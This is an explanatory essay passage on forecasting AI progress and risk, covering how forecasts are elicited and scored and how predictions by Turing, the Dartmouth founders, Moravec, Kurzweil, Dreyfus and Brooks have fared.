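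The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly change this estimate. They chose the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it happened, and usually did the same for two later dates. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

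To measure how informative a question is, the researchers calculate how much of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome the answer is expected to remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest for a probability of 50% and zero for 0% or 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the slowdown example, uncertainty about the milestone starts at H(0.48), or 0.999. Learning whether there will be a slowdown reduces it to an average of 0.7 × H(0.6) + 0.3 × H(0.2), or 0.896, a drop of about 10%. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low on this measure.

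Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used their answers, and those of colleagues standing in for experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. On average, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). Those that resolve later were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat because they were not written to predict extinction.

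The superforecasters' most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, travelling or using their money. Learning the answer would reduce their uncertainty about extinction by 3.6% on average, compared with less than 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. But the average depends heavily on one person, whose estimate of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10% if this happened, while the other seven would on average not change theirs.

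Group averages can also violate the law of total probability even when every individual's forecasts satisfy it. On average, the superforecasters gave this event a 16% chance and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. Those averages imply that the event accounts for more than twice the total risk, which is impossible. The person who expected the 100-fold increase gave the event only a 0.5% chance. Anyone who builds a forecast from survey averages should therefore do the calculation for each respondent and then average the results.

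Experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The most informative question for the experts was whether there would still be no aligned AGI (roughly, AGI that reliably does what people intend) by 2070. The experts' samples were even smaller, with four to six answers per question. The Forecasting Research Institute has since posted its ultimate question and four of the best indicators publicly, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Nobody will know until at least 2030 whether people change their minds as much as they expect to.

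### Conditional probabilities and causes

The question about aligned AGI also shows why a conditional probability does not measure the condition's effect. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise by half on average, while superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind, not that they thought preventing aligned AGI would make people safer. The researchers did not require the links in their trees to be causal.

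Similarly, in the slowdown example, the milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, but a law to slow AI would not necessarily reduce its chance by 40 points. If governments only passed such laws once progress had already stalled, the stall might entirely explain the lower chance, and the law might make no difference. If they only acted when the milestone was close, the law might reduce the chance by more than 40 points. To estimate the law's effect, a forecaster has to compare what would happen with and without it in otherwise identical circumstances.

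### When to leave a condition without a number

Some conditions are better stated as assumptions than given a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their probability for war is hard to justify with quantitative analysis. The forecasts they collected implied anything from a 36% to a 71% chance of conflict over Taiwan within 15 years. This uncertainty hardly affects their own estimate, because raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 50% to 90% only moves it from 0.3% to 0.5%. But if a milestone has a 60% chance without a war and almost none with one, the same change moves the forecast from 30% to 54%. A single figure would then mostly reflect a guess about war, so it is more useful to publish the 60% and state that it assumes no war.

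A conditional forecast is also better when the reader controls the condition. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what would happen under each choice, and a forecast that averages over those choices doesn't help. But an investor or a city planning for AI's effects cannot choose whether there will be a slowdown and needs an unconditional probability, even a rough one. A forecaster who serves both can publish a forecast for each case and, separately, the probability of a slowdown, so that readers who disagree with that probability can substitute their own.

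## How long-range forecasts are scored

A single outcome rarely shows how good a forecast was, whether or not the forecast came with conditions. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 and it doesn't arrive, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because things with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. Scores become informative only over many forecasts, and before calculating them, scorers have to turn what forecasters wrote into claims that are either true or false.

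In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He learned little from the old records, mostly because the forecasts were vague, lacked probabilities or had no point of comparison.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A judge first has to decide how many predictions a text contains. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), one volunteer judge reported marking the first part false and the second true. The forecast scores 50% if these count as two predictions, and zero if they count as one that has to be entirely right. If one false claim makes three others false, a judge can count one miss or four misses.

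AI models also have trouble identifying the predictions in a text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked two OpenAI models from 2024 to list the technology predictions in a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 on different runs, and o1 found 12 to 17. People working for the research firm Arb had found 14.

Next, the judge has to decide what would make each claim true. A measurement is enough to check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is much harder to judge. Muehlhauser asks whether it would count if a machine did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available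 sources had figures only for other years, so the judges had to estimate.

A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who does the grading. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu (2022) checked a popular claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one article cited for this figure and got 7%. Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions because he thought a single assessor was unreliable.

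The 86% also depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. The figure includes 115 of 147 predictions judged correct and another 12 judged "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, it is 78%. A two-year allowance is generous for a one-year forecast but strict for a 40-year forecast, so it makes more sense to set the allowance as a share of the forecast's time span.

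Finally, the judge has to decide how to score claims that are half right. The annual State of AI Report (2026) gives half credit when, for example, a prediction names the right trend but the wrong company. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit. For the 2025 predictions alone, half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and never edits the original wording, so readers can regrade them.

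### Turning probabilities into a score

When forecasters give no probabilities, a judge can do little more than count how many predictions came true. Muehlhauser points out that getting half of them right means something very different for a forecaster who was 90% confident than for one who was 50% confident. Most of the long-range forecasters he studied wrote "likely" or "possibly", or did not say how confident they were.

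For forecasts with probabilities, the two most common measures are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define them in a way that makes lower scores better. If p is the probability of an event, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

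A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Here is an example with three forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% | Did not happen | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.41 |

If the forecaster had said 99% instead of 60%, the Brier score for that question would have been 0.98 and the logarithmic score 4.61. At 100%, the Brier score would have been 1 and the logarithmic score infinite. A single wrong forecast made with certainty therefore makes a forecaster's average logarithmic score infinite, however accurate their other forecasts are.

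Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, forecasters would do better by exaggerating, because the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

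Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 99.9% chance has a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who said 50% every time, because lower scores are better. But the confident forecaster's logarithmic score is 1.38, twice the other's 0.69, and lower is better there too. The logarithmic score is the better choice if being certain and wrong would be disastrous.

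A judge can score an AI timeline with the continuous ranked probability score. For each date, the judge takes the forecast probability that the milestone would have arrived by then and finds how far it was from the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone had arrived and 0 if it hadn't. The score is the sum of the squares of these differences. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to each year from 2027 to 2030, and the milestone arrives in 2028. The differences at the ends of the four years are 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the score is about 0.38. A forecaster who was certain of 2030 would score 2, the number of years by which they were wrong.

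### What counts as a good score

An average Brier score of 0.14 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Choosing a random probability between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average, and flipping a coin to choose either 0% or 100% averages 0.5. If forecasters can choose only 10%, 50% or 90%, random answers average 0.36, which is a fairer baseline for the 0.21 scored by the AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

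These baselines are easy to beat. If only one in ten events on a list happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on that list comfortably beats the 50% baseline but does worse than the person who always says 10%. The State of AI Report team similarly argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its 48%, since most of the events it predicts are unlikely.

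Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the past trend, or with a poll of educated people taken when the forecasts were made. For AI forecasts the trend is usually the more useful comparison, because it shows whether a detailed model's extra assumptions make it more accurate than a straight line through the same data.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who knows almost nothing about the events can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose ten out of twenty events happen. One forecaster gives all twenty a 50% chance. Another gives 90% to ten of them, nine of which happen, and 10% to the rest, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.25, because only the second could tell which events were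 likely.

Calibration is also hard to measure with few forecasts. If a forecaster gives ten independent events an 80% chance each and only six happen, the forecaster looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer happen about one time in eight.

### How long horizons distort a record

Suppose that in 1993 ten people each predicted a different year for a milestone, spaced five years apart from 2000 to 2045, and that the milestone will arrive in 2031. By the end of 2026, six of the predictions have expired, all of them wrong. Counting only these gives a success rate of zero, even though the predictions of 2030 and 2035 will miss by only one and four years.

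Questions that ask whether something will happen by a deadline create the opposite bias, because they can resolve as "yes" at any time but usually as "no" only at the end. Imagine 100 questions with a 20-year deadline, where half the events will happen, spread evenly over the period. After ten years, 25 questions have resolved, all as "yes". A forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance then has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but will have a score of 0.41 once all 100 questions resolve. Waiting to score the set until its deadline has passed avoids this bias.

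Long-range forecasts are difficult to score because they take so long to come due. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his results in 2005. Muehlhauser found that the results labelled "long-term" mostly covered three to five years.

A large number of forecasts may also contain less evidence than it seems to. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that someone could predict the continuation of Moore's law once, or make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and the algorithms that run on them. These would mostly succeed or fail together. If every pair among n forecasts has the same correlation ρ, their average score is about as informative as that of this many independent forecasts:

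n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.9 independent forecasts. Someone who correctly predicted 20 AI benchmark scores in the same year may therefore have been right about little more than the overall pace of progress.

Easy predictions can raise a forecaster's score. If a forecaster gets two out of ten difficult predictions right and adds 30 that nobody would dispute, the success rate rises from 20% to 80%. A judge can try to correct for this by grading difficulty. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, used a five-point difficulty scale that ran from things already generally known to predictions with no trend to go on.

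Judges who know what happened may find it hard to remember how uncertain it once was. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb, which did the grading, lowered the difficulty rating of a prediction he considered impressive. Opinions recorded when the predictions were made would help, but later judges usually lack them. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* recalled marking agreement or disagreement beside each prediction in Kurzweil's book when it came out.

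People also remember striking successes and failures better than ordinary predictions. Luu points out that a futurist who gets 20 of 500 predictions right, a success rate of 4%, can still become famous by talking only about the 20. Critics can likewise talk only about the failures. Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and having Arb grade only predictions from their nonfiction. This is a sensible way to choose, but three writers are a small sample.

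Some forecasters change a prediction after it fails. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", as Luu recounts. A judge should score the original wording and treat the new version as a separate forecast.

The measure used to score a forecast sometimes changes. One survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* left the question unresolved. After publishing the analysis, Epoch AI also revised the final score on a computer-use benchmark from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%.

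### When the condition fails

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if there is one, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. It works like the conditional bets described in *Betting on conditionals* (Politzer, Over and Baratgin, 2010). A bet that "if A happens, B will happen" is won if both happen, lost if A happens without B, and void if A doesn't happen.

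Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by some date if there is no slowdown. The Brier score is then:

| | Milestone arrives in time | Milestone does not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Slowdown | Void | Void |

The forecast is void even if the milestone arrives despite a slowdown, because the forecaster said nothing about that case.

Counting a conditional forecast as a miss when its condition isn't met would also encourage forecasters to give the wrong probability. Politzer and colleagues showed people a set of chips in which three quarters of the square chips were black, and black squares made up 43% of all the chips. The correct probability for "if the chip is square, it is black" is 75%. But if every round chip counted as a miss, a forecaster would score best by saying 43%. If unmet conditions counted as successes instead, forecasters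 could build excellent records by choosing conditions that almost never come true.

A conditional forecast is void if its condition isn't met, and a void forecast adds nothing to the track record. Metaculus reduces this problem by asking for two forecasts, one for each outcome of the condition, so that one can always be scored. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Only the forecast that matches what happened to Bing is scored.

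A judge can also score the probability of the condition itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of no slowdown and a 60% chance of the milestone if there is none, and both happen. The logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 0.51, which add up to 0.87, the same score as for a single forecast of a 42% chance that both would happen. Scoring the parts separately shows whether the forecaster was better at judging politics or technology.

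This works only if the forecaster states the condition beforehand. Suppose someone gives ten events an 80% chance each and five happen, for a Brier score of 0.34. The forecaster then says that three of the failures don't count because of a pandemic, a chip shortage and a change of government. Excluding those three lowers the score to 0.21, so a forecaster who did worse than the 50% baseline, which scores 0.25, now appears to beat it. Something unusual happens in almost any ten-year period, so a forecaster can nearly always find an excuse.

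One way to test an excuse for failed forecasts is to apply it to the successful ones too. If the pandemic voided the failures, it also voided any forecasts that came true while it was disrupting the world. A forecaster who accepts this may be describing a real condition that they forgot to write down, but a judge should still score the forecast as written.

A written condition can also be too broad. The forecast "AI will reach this milestone by 2027 unless something slows progress down" can only come true or be void, since any failure would show that something had slowed progress down. Metaculus warns that questions whose only realistic outcomes are "yes" and cancellation bias forecasts and create bad incentives. It recommends stating in advance what happens if an assumption fails. The AI Futures Project's forecast would then have to specify how long a delay must be to count as "substantial"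 and who decides whether it was deliberate.

### Learning before the questions resolve

Forecasters can sometimes find out that they are overconfident before anyone knows the answers. In November 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer (Carlini, 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*).

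One question in Carlini (2025), *AI forecasting retrospective*, was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers answered with ranges, and Carlini found that at most half of the ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, because many were narrow and did not overlap. For example, if five people say 50% to 80% and five others say 90% to 99%, at most five of them can be right. Anyone unsure could have answered 0% to 100%, which was certain to be correct.

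If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges across many questions would contain the answer. Well-calibrated readers could still give ranges of which at most half can be right on a single question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. His analysis covers the group as a whole, so it does not identify which readers were overconfident. It also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If all the readers had answered 90% to 99%, their ranges would have overlapped completely, and all of them could still have been wrong.

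## How predictions by AI pioneers, futurists and sceptics fared

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are now old enough to check, and when one missed, readers can ask which of its conditions failed. Alan Turing's 1950 forecast is easy to examine because he stated several of his conditions. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of a billion binary digits would imitate people so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He thought that about sixty programmers, working steadily for those fifty years, might write the program.

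Home computers had that much memory by about 2000, but they couldn't hold a conversation. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations. Turing's milestone therefore arrived more than twenty years late, and on far larger machines. His condition about programming failed because nobody managed to write such a program by hand. GPT-4 learned from text instead.

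### The founders of the field

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, in which they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. They were some of the best-qualified people alive. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal reads as careful work. The four divided the problem into parts, recognised that exhaustive search is inefficient and suggested starting with simple models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal's estimate would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, and that it was still very wrong.

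How wrong the Dartmouth proposal was depends partly on its wording, since it predicted an advance on "one or more" of its listed problems. On a lenient reading, the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, could count as such an advance. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought it to the workshop, had developed it elsewhere, and machines that use language well took more than sixty years to build.

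Two of the proposal's assumptions failed. The first was that things people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easy for computers too. This was a natural assumption in 1955, because computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, but researchers later found that the reverse is often true, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. The proposal also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Today's language models work even though nobody has written such a description.

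Simon and Newell made more specific forecasts in 1957. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took forty years instead of ten. Their general method, searching through possible moves, worked, but they lacked computing power. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and no computer of the 1960s came close to that. This milestone was much easier to date once the hardware trend was well established. *Futurist predictions* mentions Ray Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000.

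The founders' broader forecasts did worse. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

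These forecasters assumed that programs which worked on small, tidy problems would also work on large, messy ones. The programs usually didn't, because the number of possibilities to search grew far faster than computing power. Cuts to AI research funding by the British and US governments in the 1970s are a weak excuse for the failed forecasts, since the cuts were partly a response to disappointing results.

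The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, by which he meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He was wrong, but only slightly by the usual scoring rules, because "more probable than not" may mean little more than 50%. Good also expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's systems better than most forecasts of the 1960s do. Armstrong and Sotala list an earlier forecast of his, from 1962, and one of Armstrong's own, from 2007, among those based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

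### Moravec's hardware dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that matching the brain would take ten trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at the rate measured up to then, he calculated, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. By 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could perform more than ten trillion arithmetic operations a second. No program run on such a card that year had anything like human intelligence, so anyone who read his hardware date as a date for AI would have been wrong, even though his extrapolation was good. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

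His figure covers the computing power needed to run a mind but omits the computation needed to train one. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by the Epoch AI estimate used earlier. A $1,000 machine performing ten trillion operations a second would need more than 60,000 years to do that. AI companies did it by running many thousands of chips at once, so the date depended on how much someone would spend on a single system as well as on the price of a computer.

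### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala examined whether forecasts like these were typical, using a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had assembled from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Seven fell after 2100, and the rest had a standard deviation of 26 years. Over a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made.

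Some of that spread reflects when the predictions were made. If people had made predictions at an even rate from 1950 to 2012 and had all said "in twenty years", the predicted dates would still have had a standard deviation of about 18 years. Removing this effect would reduce the standard deviation from 26 years to about 19. That is still a lot of disagreement, and predictions were often fifty years apart.

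The study also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and like the others, they tended to be for 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala thought this made it likely that newer predictions had the same errors. The pattern is a good reason to doubt the newer dates, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A prediction of "15 to 25 years" made in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI to take over AI research at the start of that period.

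The study's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rests on a mistake. The study compared 62 expert predictions with 33 others and found standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Of these, 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the others gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The study had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

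AI Impacts re-sorted the same predictions by the forecasters' occupations. People working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This may be because optimists are more likely to choose that work, so it doesn't show who was more accurate. The mistake doesn't affect the overall spread or the preference for 15 to 25 years.

Lack of feedback is another reason to doubt experts' dates. Armstrong and colleagues review research on expert judgement and find that experts do badly at tasks where they get little or no feedback. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may not find out until after they retire.

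### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains enough dated claims to assess his track record. Nine volunteers assessed 172 claims from its predictions for 2009, in random order, and counted a claim as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They could not decide in 11% of cases. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged the predictions more harshly, but its assessment was neither randomised nor blind.

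Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 claims. The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true" and 52% "false".

| Who scored | What they scored | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
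| Nine volunteers | 172 claims for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | Claims for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers | 105 claims for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% |

Kurzweil's own counts are much higher than all the others. He commissioned the reviews behind them, so Armstrong and colleagues treat them as self-assessments and conclude that he makes poor use of feedback. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that he calls a product "common" once a shop sells it, even if few people own it. People still cite the 86% figure, as in the title of the 2026 article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, by his business associate Peter Diamandis.

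Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the claims were specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power across the internet to form virtual supercomputers as powerful as a brain. Luu finds that the few correct predictions on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse and that many people would have cochlear implants. Both judgements may be fair, since they concern different lists.

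### Where Kurzweil's trends broke

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying trends because he saw technology businesses build what they had planned and still fail through bad timing. He also got the timing wrong in many of his own failed predictions, for several reasons.

Computing kept getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, as Kurzweil expected, but more slowly than he predicted. He forecast that in 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in that year's money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. At one doubling a year, that gap is 11 years of progress. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a cheaper machine with good graphics cards would have come closer, especially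 on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, though it would still have fallen well short.

Luu attributes part of the shortfall to Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing growth. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the history of computing that included an old point from before silicon chips, which made growth look faster than exponential. He also relied on smaller transistors continuing to use proportionately less power, which had let designers run chips faster for decades. Chip engineers of the time already expected trouble, and undergraduates in the field were learning to doubt that this would continue. The power savings soon ended. Transistors kept shrinking, so Moore's law held for some time, but each new generation brought a smaller gain in speed.

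He made a similar mistake about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year per year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year per year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue indefinitely.

His predictions about physical products did especially badly. Computers in 2019 did not use carbon nanotubes, and people did not wear displays that projected three-dimensional callers into the room. All 34 assessors agreed that five of the claims were false, including several about virtual reality. His predictions about software look better. Neural networks became very widely used, and speech transcription and machine translation, which were poor in 2009, now work well enough for ordinary conversation.

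Other predictions failed because people didn't want what the technology already allowed. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019. The tools existed, but most people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic of 2020, when both predictions seem to have come true within months. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19, so both remained misses. This was right, because a better projection of computing trends would not have helped anyone predict the pandemic.

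### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In June 2024 some readers thought he had moved his date for AGI to about 2032, but *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) reports his reply that he had not. He still expected that by 2029 AI would be able to perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and said only that matching the best human poets might take longer.

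The date seemed extreme in 1999 but no longer does. It is later than the AI Futures Project's current forecast for an AI that replaces AI researchers. It is also close to 2030, the year by which forecasting sites gave AGI even odds in late 2025. These forecasts are for different milestones, though, and the date is still three years away.

Readers of the 2019 results discussed whether Kurzweil's predictions are just early. If they come true ten years late, his 2029 forecast moves to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, counting from 1999, it moves to 2059. One reader gave the first explanation a 15% chance and the second a 25% chance. Neither fits recent AI progress very well, because software has been catching up with his schedule while displays and nanotubes have not.

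If AGI arrives in 2029, Ray Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly but been partly wrong about how it would be reached. He expected cheap personal computers to match the computing power of a brain first. Instead, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on data centres, which gave them far more computing power than a forecast based on the price of home computers would suggest.

### Dreyfus and Searle

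Sceptics also make forecasts, though fewer of them give dates. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for RAND that compared AI researchers to alchemists. Dreyfus had no background in computing, but Armstrong and colleagues find much of the paper remarkably accurate. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he described a cycle in which early success leads to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also saw that ambiguous language would be a serious obstacle, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes they cannot put into rules.

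Dreyfus was less reliable about particular abilities. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with expecting good chess programs to be a long way off. That was true of programs that could beat a champion, but a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967.

His largest mistake was to treat the weaknesses of existing methods as limits of digital computers. He wrote that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines. He thought that people would eventually need machines that were not digital. That conclusion holds only if digital computers can only follow rules that people have written out. Neural networks learn to recognise objects without such rules, and they run on digital computers, so researchers overcame the obstacle he had described without needing a different kind of machine.

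The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 concerns whether AI truly understands and sets no limit on what it can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extract some predictions from the reasoning around it. One is that researchers who gave symbols suggestive names, such as "block" or "red", were mistaking labels for understanding and would not succeed. This was right, since most of the field later abandoned the approach. Another is that a team building AI out of brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than a team programming ordinary computers. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2014 that it was too early to judge this prediction. AI on ordinary computers has since been far more successful, although the networks that run on them are loosely based on the brain.

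### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, is unusual among sceptics because he published a long list of dated predictions. He has scored the list every year since he posted it on 1 January 2018. For most items, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. For a few he gave a latest year, and for some he wrote "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) finds that the predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

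In the summer Brooks closed seven more of his predictions early. Nineteen remain open, none with a date before 2030 (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | A similar service ran in San Francisco eight years early, with remote human help |
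| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A widely agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
| A talking assistant with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
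| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |

Brooks has a strong record on robots and cars. Some people called him a pessimist about electric cars in 2018, yet their share of US sales in 2025 was less than a third of the figure he gave. His robotics predictions have also held up, despite heavy publicity for humanoid robots.

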